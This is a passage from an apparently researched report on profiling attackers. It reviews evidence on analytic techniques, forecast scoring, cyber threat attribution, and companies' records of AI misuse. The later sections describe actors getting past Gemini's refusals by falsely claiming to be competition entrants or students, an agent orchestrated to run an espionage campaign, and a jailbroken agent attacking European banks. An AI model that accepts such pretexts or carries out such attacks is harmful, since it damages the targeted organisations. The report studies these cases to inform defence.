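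A better objection is that real intelligence doesn't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with a neat problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That doesn't quite follow, because a matrix might be most useful when there is too much material to remember, or when nobody has yet listed the possible explanations.

Karvetski and Mandel therefore tried vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020). They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using evidence that included words such as "likely" and letter and number codes for each informant's reliability. Participants first said what probability each term meant to them, so the researchers could work out what each person should have concluded. The judgements of people who used analysis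 of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more coherent than those of people who didn't, and both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because the cases had no right answer.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The participants' pooled answers were more accurate before they used it. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. In the intrusion case, the same mistake would be to give "never asked for money" and "left no ransom note" separate rows.

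In a 2016 experiment, Martha Whitesmith tested whether ACH reduces bias, using a disguised version of the intelligence about Iraq's weapons (her chapter summaries appear in ScienceGate's *serial position effects*). The version of ACH taught to Britain's intelligence agencies had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the information swayed people. Whitesmith also reviewed earlier research and found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence than elsewhere, which makes experiments on students a little more relevant.

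One of those experiments, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* by Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose six of 24 questions to ask. Half of the questions could incriminate the suspect and half could help to clear him. Students who had learned ACH and students who had only read about biases both preferred questions that might clear him, and the two groups did not differ in how guilty they thought he was. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

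The most favourable result came from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an early test by Lehner, Adelman and two colleagues. In this test of only 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias in those with no experience of analysis, but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

In 2024, reviewers found no published tests of ACH other than these six experiments. Together they show little or no overall benefit to judgement and possibly some harm, although parts of the method may help. Most of the samples were small, and Mandel co-wrote three of the reports, but the other three teams didn't find much benefit either.

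A looser technique might do better. Researchers funded by a US intelligence research agency designed one called TRACE, which lets people work through a problem in any order. They recruited American graduates online and compared TRACE with a technique with fixed steps and with unaided reasoning. People who used TRACE reasoned best. However, the fixed technique differed from ACH because it had no matrix and counted supporting evidence. The result also concerns the quality of people's reasoning, and a well-argued conclusion can still be wrong.

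### The case for structure

Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that researchers should judge ACH by the quality of the analysis rather than by accuracy, because circumstances change and it is hard to say whether a probability was right. Some evidence favours structured techniques by that standard.

In a pilot study for the RAND Corporation, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) reviewed about 60 intelligence products. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This could matter a good deal to a developer that has only thought about novices and states, because it has to think of another kind of attacker before it can test for one. But the techniques weren't assigned at random, and analysts may have chosen them for open-ended questions, which would call for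 a wider range of outcomes anyway. Artner and colleagues don't regard the pilot as definitive.

Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is more favourable. It reviewed a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three of 12 techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. Mandel and colleagues reject a similar conclusion about ACH that Coulthart published in 2017, because the underlying studies were weak and their findings mixed. In the dissertation, both the review and an experiment with 21 graduate students suggested that weighing the evidence matters more than looking for contradictions, which counts against ACH's scoring rule.

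Another argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail. If an analyst blames a state for an attack, a colleague can check the matrix, see that the conclusion depends on one row and challenge it. This would be useful even if ACH didn't make the average analyst more accurate. But in the experiment on British analysts, nine of the 25 who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A colleague who checked those matrices would have learned little about why the analysts reached their conclusions. Artner and colleagues likewise found that some products did not make their key assumptions or logic clear.

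### Analysts who use AI

AI could help analysts in a more basic way, by finding the relevant facts in time. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave German soldiers 50 news articles and half an hour to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered questions, summarised articles and picked out names and places, while another 15 had only a keyword search. The researchers marked the soldiers' answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had worked without AI and taken nearly four hours on average.

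The soldiers with AI did better overall, and their probabilities were closer to the experts'. They had a clear advantage on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured, but there was no significant difference on questions that required an argument. The AI search also failed two trick questions. When asked which other countries had taken part in the American air strike that followed, it gave a wrong answer instead of "none". An analyst who asked such a tool which state was behind an intrusion might get the name of a state even if criminals had done it.

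The experiment's standard was agreement with experts, who could themselves be wrong about a disputed attack. The AI was also fairly basic compared with today's models, so the results may understate how much AI could now help analysts.

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used specialised AI agents. There was only one team of each kind, so differences between the students could explain any difference in their work.

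Structured techniques don't reliably help AI models either. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from fields such as accident investigation and computer failures, removed the experts' conclusions, and asked 15 models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this with and without a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned these comparisons into ratings.

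With the techniques, Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60, on a scale where more than 360 points had separated the best model from the worst. How good a model was to begin with had almost no relationship to how much it gained. The techniques could lead a model to narrow its list of hypotheses, although agencies adopted them partly to prevent that. The ratings measure how good the hypotheses looked to a judge, not whether they were true, and there are stronger models now. But a company that has an AI model investigate suspicious accounts shouldn't assume telling it to use ACH will help.

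### Pooling, recalibrating and keeping score

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by doing arithmetic on the analysts' answers afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1. If an analyst had given the tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the total was 1.2, so they would take 0.05 off each. The adjustment cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging everyone's adjusted answers cut it to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original error. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three analysts, so an agency wouldn't need many analysts to benefit.

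Some of this improvement arose simply because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, and someone who gave every tribe 25 per cent would have had an error of only about 0.14. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it didn't do for random answers, so the analysts must have had some relevant knowledge that averaging brought out.

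Pooling judgements can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If ten analysts all ignore how rare state intrusions are, averaging their estimates won't correct the error. Pooling also can't supply knowledge that nobody has, such as the number of would-be attackers, on which experts in AI risk modelling disagree widely.

Recalibration uses an analyst's record to correct later forecasts. If events that an agency's analysts give a 70 per cent chance happen 85 per cent of the time, the agency can treat their next 70 per cent forecast as 85 per cent. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that strategic intelligence forecasts tended to be underconfident in this way, and that making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the underconfidence. The forecasts were already fairly good, and the National Research Council cites earlier work by Mandel in which Canadian analysts' probabilities were well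 calibrated. Intelligence analysts can evidently give useful probabilities for some future events, but these forecasts concerned world affairs, which have a much longer record than AI misuse.

All of this depends on analysts stating probabilities as numbers. The US National Intelligence Council has resisted doing so because numbers might suggest more rigour than the analysts intend. The National Research Council replies that words such as "rarely" mean different things to different people, and that analysts can show their uncertainty by giving a range, such as 60 to 70 per cent. It also suggests showing how the estimate would change under different assumptions.

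The Brier score is a simple measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. After enough forecasts, an agency can see whether people who use ACH, role play or an AI assistant do better than their colleagues, and it could have settled much of the argument about structured techniques this way years ago.

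Training in probability also seems to help. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2015 study by Mandel in which analysts judged how likely two rival hypotheses were and then chose between them. Only 53 per cent consistently chose the one they had judged more likely. That rose to 83 per cent after brief training in thinking in numbers of cases, as with the 27 criminal and 6 state intrusions in the example above.

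An AI developer could start by forecasting outcomes that will be known within months, such as how many accounts it will ban for ransomware next quarter, or whether investigators will link a state to the next large intrusion that uses its model. It could ask three people to answer separately, average their probabilities and publish the accuracy scores. Good scores would justify some trust in the same people's forecasts about fraud and hacking, but would be much weaker evidence that they can forecast a first AI-assisted biological attack, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a starting probability.

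## How well has cyber threat intelligence identified and anticipated attackers?

Profiles should work better for computer break-ins than for most AI misuse, because analysts have many past cases and often see the same attackers again. Cyber threat intelligence is the information they collect about those attackers, their tools and their methods. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) reports that leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for it.

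### From a break-in to a group profile

Suppose a security company investigates break-ins at a shipping firm, a port authority and a transport ministry. In each case it records the intruder's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) and collects indicators, which are traces such as the address of a server the intruder used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The first two break-ins involved the same server, and all three involved the same unusual program, so an analyst groups the break-ins into one cluster and names it. Later the analyst attributes the cluster to a foreign intelligence service, and the company warns other ports that they may be next.

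The clustering may be wrong, because two attackers can rent the same server or buy the same program, and one attacker can switch to a different server and program. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, forms clusters from partial information, when nobody knows what the attackers want. It calls activity a campaign only when it looks coordinated and has a clear objective. In the example, if somebody else broke into the ministry, the group's profile will include an interest in governments that the group doesn't have.

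Attribution needs further evidence, such as the intruders' language or working hours, and some companies try to do without attribution. Dragos' *Threat Analytics and Activity Groups* describes sorting attackers by how they operate rather than who they are. Sophos' *enough attribution to count* compares clusters to "partial fingerprints", which might not convict anyone but can help defenders recognise an intruder and respond faster. Sophos adds that the same approach works for serial killers, but Bateman and Salfati found little consistency in serial killers' crimes.

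Predicting a group's next target also requires assuming that its goals will stay the same, but an intelligence service can give its hackers new orders overnight.

Suppose the analyst has a 90 per cent chance of having clustered the break-ins correctly and, if so, an 80 per cent chance of having named the right state. Suppose also that the group, whoever it is, has a 60 per cent chance of attacking another port this year. The chance that all three claims are right is then 43 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6). The ports don't need to know which state is responsible, and without that claim the chance rises to 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6). A company that wants to give useful warnings may therefore do better to leave the attribution out.

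### How much of a group's activity do vendors see?

Threat intelligence contracts usually forbid customers to share the data, so outsiders have rarely been able to check it. Bouwman's team got access because one member interned at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. They compared the indicators each vendor published between 2013 and 2018 for 22 groups that both said they tracked. On average, only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of a group's indicators came from both vendors, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21 per cent, for server addresses.

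The vendors' lists could both be accurate despite overlapping so little. If a group has 1,000 servers and two vendors each independently find 100 of them, about ten servers will be on both lists. With 190 servers on at least one list, the overlap is about 5 per cent. Neither list contains a mistake, but each leaves out 90 per cent of the group's servers.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many they catch twice. By the same reasoning, if the two vendors' lists were equally long and independent, an overlap of 2.5 to 4.0 per cent would mean that each vendor saw about 5 to 8 per cent of a group's indicators. The true share could be higher if the vendors' customers are in different countries, because each vendor would see attacks the other had little chance of seeing. It could be lower if both vendors mostly watch the same victims.

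Low overlap could also result from mistakes. One vendor may have attributed somebody else's servers to a group, or researchers may treat two vendors' names as equivalent when they refer to different groups. Bouwman and colleagues matched the names using a list kept by a security researcher, and could link only about 30 per cent of all the indicators to a group on it. Overlap alone can't separate these explanations, but it does show that a customer of one vendor shouldn't treat that vendor's profile of a group as complete.

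When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second published it an average of more than a month after the first. This average is based on only 44 shared indicators, and nobody knows when the attackers first used them. Still, a defender who blocks an address a month late may be blocking one the attacker has already abandoned.

Free sources have similar gaps. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) studied 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses, most of them from public lists, sharing platforms and a paid service that gathers other people's feeds. Among addresses reported for scanning other computers, 73 per cent appeared in only one feed. So did 88 per cent of those reported for guessing passwords, and over 97 per cent in the other four categories, which included malware and spam.

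Some of the entries were clearly wrong. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 feeds contained at least one address that was unreachable on the internet at the time, though some spam feeds may list such addresses on purpose. They also found addresses belonging to very popular websites in 21 feeds, some of them among those 33. A company that automatically blocked everything on those 21 lists would have cut its staff off from sites they used. The feeds mostly describe machines and contain little information about who is behind them, so they are evidence about coverage and accuracy in general, and only indirectly about profiles.

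Very little of the threat intelligence that organisations share publicly is about actors. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about six million records in the STIX format from ten public sources. More than 90 per cent were malware signatures or web addresses. Of the data on threat actors, 19 per cent contained incorrect information. Jin and colleagues were checking whether people had filled in the fields as the standard intends, so this figure doesn't measure how often actors were falsely accused. But software that sorts attacks by actor will still inherit the errors.

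### Do groups behave distinctively?

Attackers can easily change indicators such as server addresses. The Pyramid of Pain, a widely used model, therefore ranks TTPs as the most valuable evidence, on the theory that an attacker can replace a server in minutes but struggles to learn new habits. Attribution also requires those habits to differ between groups, just as crime linkage requires burglars to differ from one another.

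In *Kitten or Panda?*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2026) used two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia, to count the attacker groups with at least one behaviour that no other group shared.

| Source of the profiles | Behaviour considered | Groups with something unique |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Techniques | 34% |
| ATT&CK | Software | 73% |
| Malpedia | Software | 24% |
| Both catalogues | Techniques and software | Under 30% |
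| Both, with details from further threat reports | Techniques, software and exploited vulnerabilities | 36% |

Software appears to identify groups very well in ATT&CK but poorly in Malpedia, the broader collection. A program linked to only one group in a small catalogue may be linked to several in a larger one. A larger catalogue may also include many groups about which analysts have recorded almost nothing, and a group with two recorded behaviours is unlikely to have a unique one. The remaining 64 per cent of groups may therefore have habits that nobody has recorded yet. Unrecorded habits are little help to an analyst attributing an attack today, or to Anthropic, which has mapped the activity of banned accounts to ATT&CK.

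The test is strict in one respect, because a combination of common techniques can be distinctive. Suppose a catalogue has 180 groups, and an intruder uses three techniques, each used by 18 of them. If groups choose their techniques independently, on average only 0.18 groups will use all three. In practice the choices aren't independent, since there are a limited number of ways to do something like hide a program.

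Mouchoux and Moerman (2024), in *To Change Or To Stick*, looked for combinations of this kind. They used software to extract the group and techniques mentioned in each of 17,153 articles from 2007 to 2020. They then searched for pairs in which one technique tended to accompany another, such as a way of encoding data with a way of encrypting it. They report that the five groups with the most pairs, all suspected of working for states, had very few pairs in common, and conclude that attackers have statistical "signatures". The shared pairs mostly involved hiding malicious code or exploring the victim's network.

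This is some evidence that well-documented groups have recognisable habits, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Mouchoux and Moerman combined everything written about each group over 13 years, so, as they acknowledge, they couldn't tell whether its habits had changed. They also did not test whether the signatures could identify the group behind a new attack. Their similarity table also contains an error. For each pair of groups, it gives the number of shared items divided first by the total number of different items and then by the size of the smaller set. The second result can't be lower than the first, but it is for several pairs.

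A better test compares separate attacks by the same group. In *High Stakes, Low Certainty*, van der Horst, Kho and colleagues (2025) did this for ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment. They took 27 reports of attacks in 2023 from a European security company and listed the techniques in each. For any two attacks, they divided the number of shared techniques by the number in the shorter list. The average was 0.37 for attacks by the same gang and 0.21 for attacks by different gangs. If the shorter list had 20 techniques, two attacks by the same gang would share about seven of them, and two by different gangs about four.

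So behaviour does carry some information, possibly more than these averages suggest, because the comparisons between gangs pooled all the reports on each gang, and longer lists tend to overlap more. But individual scores varied a lot. The two attacks by a gang called Royal scored only 0.25 against each other, while Royal's combined list scored 0.42 against that of another gang, Black Basta. An analyst who relied on techniques could easily have put the Royal attacks in separate clusters. The techniques that seemed unique to a gang in the company's reports also didn't match those that seemed unique in reports by the US government's cybersecurity agency.

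Ransomware gangs are hard to profile partly because they often work like franchises. Core members write the software and lend it to affiliates, who break into companies in their own ways and may work for several gangs. A security company's profile of a gang may therefore describe whichever affiliates happened to attack its clients. One investigator told van der Horst's team that the chance of meeting the same affiliate twice was very low. Gangs also change their names after police action or sanctions, and members take old habits with them to new gangs.

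The 20 specialists interviewed for the study mostly use simpler methods to identify ransomware gangs. They start with the ransom note, which usually names the gang, and check that the contact address in it belongs to that gang. They then compare the servers and malware with those from earlier cases. The note is useful because gangs want victims to know whom to pay. Attackers who don't name themselves are harder to identify, and they probably include most people who misuse AI.

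Twelve of the 20 specialists raised the legal and financial consequences of naming the wrong gang. For example, a victim who pays a gang that is under sanctions may face a fine or prosecution. One specialist also said that companies sometimes mark an attribution as high confidence when they are far from certain, because they think a lower rating would discredit their research. By contrast, the government analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study, who had no commercial interest in their assessments, were underconfident.

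### False trails

Attackers who know what evidence analysts use to identify them can plant false clues. On February 9, 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and some analysts saw links to China.

Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then examined one file's hidden header, which records the tools a programmer used to build the file. The header exactly matched one from Lazarus malware, but the code beneath it came from newer tools. Somebody had copied the header to frame Lazarus. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and several others.

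Reassuringly, analysts caught the forgery within a few weeks, because the forger changed one clue but left another that contradicted it. But analysts record an undetected false trail as an ordinary attribution, so we can't tell from the known cases how often the trick works.

An attacker's motive gives some indication of whether it is likely to pose as someone else. A ransomware gang has little reason to, because it depends on its reputation for restoring files after payment, but a state may have good reason to look like a criminal gang. Van der Horst and colleagues mention a Chinese and a North Korean group that have used ransomware while apparently serving their governments, although it isn't clear whether they meant to mislead anyone or just wanted the money.

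### Whose attackers get profiled?

Security companies mostly see and investigate attacks on their customers, and they publish only some of what they find. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay compared public reports by security companies with those by independent research centres. They found that the companies neglected attacks on civil society, such as campaign groups and journalists, who can rarely afford expensive protection. The companies reported mostly on sophisticated attacks on prominent victims, partly because such reports also serve as advertising.

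Uneven reporting can distort a profile even when every report is accurate. Suppose a group attacks 50 banks and 50 charities, and companies report 40 of the attacks on banks but only five of those on charities. In the published record, 89 per cent of the group's victims are banks. An analyst would say the group targets banks, and the charities would get no warning.

Bouwman and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in reports sold to customers. Government and finance were the top two of 16 sectors, but civil society was third. Vendors may tell customers about attacks on activists that they don't publicise, or the two vendors studied may be unusual. A vendor's nationality may also affect what it reports. The head of an oil and gas company's threat intelligence team told the researchers that an American vendor would never report on American spying.

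### One group, many names

Each company names its own clusters, so the same attackers end up with several names. Mouchoux and Moerman's software had to recognise 20 names and spellings for a single Russian group, including APT28, Fancy Bear, Sofacy and Pawn Storm. A defender who sees two of these names may prepare for two groups, or may not realise that a new report describes a group they already know about.

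Some of the confusion arises only because companies use different names for the same group, and they have begun to reduce it. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike, two of the largest security vendors, announced that they had matched their names for more than 80 groups and were continuing the work. Google and Palo Alto Networks agreed to contribute. The companies kept their own names and published a translation between them, which is sensible because each name stands for a cluster of activity built from that company's evidence.

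Translating between companies' names for groups is harder when the companies draw the boundaries between groups in different places. Mouchoux and Moerman's list treats Andariel as another name for Lazarus, whereas ATT&CK gives it a separate entry. If one company tracks a single large cluster where another tracks three small ones, their names don't match one to one, and whoever writes the list has to decide whether the names refer to the same people. Companies can't settle that without comparing evidence, some of which they sell.

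### Attributions that held up

Even so, analysts have sometimes identified attackers precisely. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant linked a group it called APT1, which had been stealing from companies for years, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant also traced several individual hackers, including one who used the nickname UglyGorilla. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of the same unit, including UglyGorilla.

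None of the five has stood trial, so the accusations in the indictment remain unproven. The indictment also wasn't fully independent of Mandiant's report, which prosecutors could read. But prosecutors have access to evidence that private companies lack, and they named particular people. Together with the charges over Olympic Destroyer, the case suggests that long investigations of persistent, well-documented state groups can identify the culprit correctly. Such cases are the easiest to confirm, though, and prosecutors don't publish the attributions they investigated and found to be wrong.

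In one of Bouwman's 14 interviews, a bank described separately asking four vendors what they knew about an advanced attacker it was dealing with. One knew nothing, and three offered a theory. Judging by its own observations, the bank decided that two were right and the third was "totally wrong". It repeated the exercise a few times and kept the two vendors that had done well. This is an anecdote about past attacks, and the bank could have been mistaken, but few of the other customers seem to have tested their vendors even that much. One research manager said that evaluation came down to the analysts' feelings.

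### Warnings about the next target

A profile is most useful to a defender when it shows who is in danger. In June 2025 an analyst at Google warned American insurers about Scattered Spider, a loose gang that often gets into companies by impersonating their employees. The gang tended to concentrate on one industry at a time. It had recently attacked retailers, and Google was now seeing break-ins at insurance companies that looked like its work. Four days later the insurer Aflac disclosed that a cybercrime group had broken into its network.

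Google's warning was a sensible use of a profile, since the gang's habits gave other insurers a reason to act quickly. But Aflac had noticed the intrusion four days before the warning, and the company did not name the gang. Google had extended a pattern that was already visible. Predicting that insurance would be the next industry while the gang was still attacking retailers would have been much harder.

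Other warnings are difficult to check. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. It judged with moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. US agencies later confirmed that the group was inside networks in several sectors, including energy and water. This supports Microsoft's account of the intrusions, but its prediction about the group's plans could be tested only in a crisis.

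If vendors stated the industry, the period and a probability in each warning about targets, customers could score the warnings like any other forecast. But a high score might have nothing to do with the profile. Suppose an analyst predicts each month for a year which of ten industries a gang will target, and is right nine times. Random guessing would be right about once. If the gang changed industry only three times that year, though, naming the previous month's industry every time would also have been right nine times. The analyst's knowledge of the gang would then have added nothing, unless some of the nine correct predictions were for months when the gang switched.

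Even this score depends on attributing the later attacks correctly. If analysts expect a gang to attack insurers, they may be quicker to blame it for the next break-in at an insurance company, which will then count as a success for the forecast. To prevent this, the people who attribute the attack should not know the forecast, and they should leave the victim's industry out of the evidence. Forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit mostly avoid the attribution problem.

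## What do records of AI misuse show about the people behind it?

An AI company can read what an attacker typed, including failed attempts and questions that only a beginner would ask, while a security vendor has to infer the attacker's traits from traces on the victim's computers. If skill separates the most dangerous misusers from the rest, as developers assume when they sort misusers into skill tiers, these conversations should show it.

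The best public test so far is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done with Claude, picked out the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, producing 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

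Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. About two thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, and 84 per cent used it to avoid detection in some way. Far fewer used it once they were inside a victim's network. For example, 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to get from one computer to others on the same network (lateral movement).

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user was seeking, and the harm that followed or could have followed.

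Risk analysts often multiply such factors. Anthropic adds them instead, because it wants to know which accounts deserve attention even when one factor is missing or unclear. Guru and colleagues give two examples of users who would score zero under multiplication. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool might accidentally produce working attack code without wanting to harm anyone. Another user might have clear malicious intent and working malware, but no known victim.

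The disadvantage of adding the factors is that very different accounts can get the same score. If each factor were worth up to 33 points, a user with 30 for profile, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact would score 60, and so would a user with 20 for each. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores can help a company decide which accounts to investigate first, but an analyst shouldn't use them to estimate future losses.

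### What went with a high score

The attributes that analysts usually rely on were weak guides to the score:

| Attribute | Relationship with the risk score |
|---|---|
| Technical skill | r = 0.28 (with skill removed from the score) |
| Number of techniques | r = 0.27 |
| Interface (chat, coding tool or direct software connection) | No statistically significant difference |
| Lateral movement | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

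A correlation of 0.28 means skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures followed a bell curve, the more skilled of two random users would score higher on the rest about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide. The median user tried 16, which Guru and colleagues say might, five years ago, have suggested a well-resourced operation.

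The users behind the highest-risk accounts stood out by using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. Some techniques of this kind, such as extracting stored passwords, were three to five times as common among these accounts as in the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or above also rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

If these findings hold for misusers in general, a company that mainly watches its most skilled users will miss many of the people it should worry about. But skill could matter more than the correlation suggests, for several reasons.

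### Would the findings hold for other misusers?

Guru and colleagues studied only the 832 accounts banned by Anthropic for which they had enough detail to identify techniques. The study therefore leaves out users who were never caught and banned users whose records lacked that detail.

This kind of selection can hide or even reverse a real relationship. For example, a group of 1,000 misusers might include 200 skilled users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and 800 unskilled users, of whom 80 are dangerous. If investigators write a detailed file on everyone who is either skilled or dangerous, they will have files on all 200 skilled users, half of them dangerous, and on 80 unskilled users, all of them dangerous. Anyone who studied only the files would conclude that unskilled users were more likely to be dangerous, although in the whole group skilled users are five times as likely to be. Anthropic's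 selection was probably much less extreme, but investigators may well learn more about users who are impressive or alarming.

Skill is also hard to judge from a conversation, because an expert in a hurry may type the same short request as a beginner. Random errors in the skill ratings would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If only half of the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between users, the true correlation would be about 0.40 (0.28/√0.5), which is still modest.

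The score adds the model's contribution to the impact, and these may also vary with skill in opposite directions. A novice may need more help from the model, while an expert may do more damage with whatever help it gives. The combined score could then hide two strong relationships. Correlating skill with each part separately would show whether this happened, but measuring uplift would still take controlled trials.

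The result for lateral movement is partly built into the scoring, which gives the most weight to techniques like this one. If a rule adds ten points for lateral movement, people who use it tend to score ten points higher, whether or not they do any damage. Guru and colleagues removed this kind of overlap when they tested skill, but they compared techniques using the full score. Their finding is still plausible, because someone moving around inside a network already has a victim.

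The rise from 33 to 56 per cent could have several causes. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of it. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, and since the score counts the model's contribution, the same people could have scored higher without becoming more skilled or more malicious. The share could also have risen without any increase in the number of riskier accounts. For example, it would rise from 33 to 56 per cent if investigators documented 100 such accounts among 300 in the first half of the year and 100 among 178 in the second.

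Finally, the study can't show how many people were involved or how they were organised, because one attacker can open several accounts and a group can share one.

### A state group with an ordinary list of techniques

One actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, got the maximum score of 100. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Its record contains 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar records, and several low-risk accounts had more than 30.

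GTG-1002 was unusual in how it combined the techniques. Its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to freely available hacking tools. They built software that let Claude Code look for weaknesses, break in, move through the network and collect data, making many of the decisions itself. Most other users asked for code and carried out the attacks themselves. The version of ATT&CK that Anthropic used had no entry for this kind of automation, so counting techniques could not reveal it.

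Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, meaning how well someone gets an AI agent to run a whole operation, has replaced technical skill as the difference between low-risk and high-risk actors. They rely heavily on one case, and building a system that can run an operation is itself a technical skill. A profile that rated skill with AI separately from skill at hacking, as Zhang's scheme does, could have captured what made GTG-1002 different.

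The type of actor wasn't surprising, either. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and an analyst asked beforehand who would first automate espionage on this scale would probably have named a state. The case is therefore evidence against counting techniques, but not against profiling. A profile would have been much less useful for screening, because the operators had no reason to tell Anthropic whom they worked for. Anthropic could identify them only after investigating their activity.

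### What OpenAI and Google see

Other companies' reports describe a somewhat different set of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) emphasises that misusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. They may also use several companies' models at different stages of their work, as one Chinese influence operator did.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers both criminals and groups working for governments. North Korean hackers already known for stealing cryptocurrency used Google's Gemini model to research cryptocurrency and write deceptive messages. An Iranian group that had previously relied on public tools used Gemini to develop its own malware. A suspected Chinese actor used it for help with cloud systems it didn't know well. Criminals advertised AI tools on underground forums, and almost every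 notable tool offered help with phishing.

In these examples, the groups' aims mostly stayed the same while their abilities changed. A profile of the North Korean group written before it used AI would still have been right about what it wanted to steal, but the Iranian group's profile would have needed an updated assessment of its skill. This suggests that motive and choice of target may stay accurate longer than other parts of a profile, at least for established groups. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because analysts may have recognised the groups partly by their targets.

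Google also found that attackers lied about themselves. When Gemini refused to help one China-linked actor attack a system, the actor claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful information. The Iranian group posed as students working on a university project. A company that profiled these users from what they said about themselves would have classified hackers working for a state as students or competition participants.

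Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up their existing work and rarely to attempt new kinds of attack. That would support profiling based on past behaviour. But most of these reports predate the summer of 2026, when more cases emerged of people letting AI agents do most of the work.

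The companies also differ in what they look for. Anthropic's study covers only hacking, so it includes influence operators only if they also hacked. Google employs analysts who track state groups, and it names several of those groups. If one company reports mostly spies and another mostly propagandists, the difference may come from the companies' investigators rather than their users.

### Attackers with little skill

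TechRadar reported in June 2026 that a beginner had broken into 14 companies using "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex. The AI agents did the technical work, but the hacker left serious gaps in his own security (Fadilpašić, 2026).

A French-speaking attacker went further in the autumn, according to an investigation by the security company SOCRadar that Faisal describes in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*. Over nine days, the attacker gave an AI agent 1,801 orders in misspelled French, and the agent wrote the software and attacked more than 50 banks, insurers and town halls. Most of Zhang's attributes would have placed him near the bottom of the scale. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports another case, in which a single hacker allegedly broke into more than 100 companies' websites at an estimated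 cost of about $5,000, which falls in the second-lowest of Zhang's five tiers for money.

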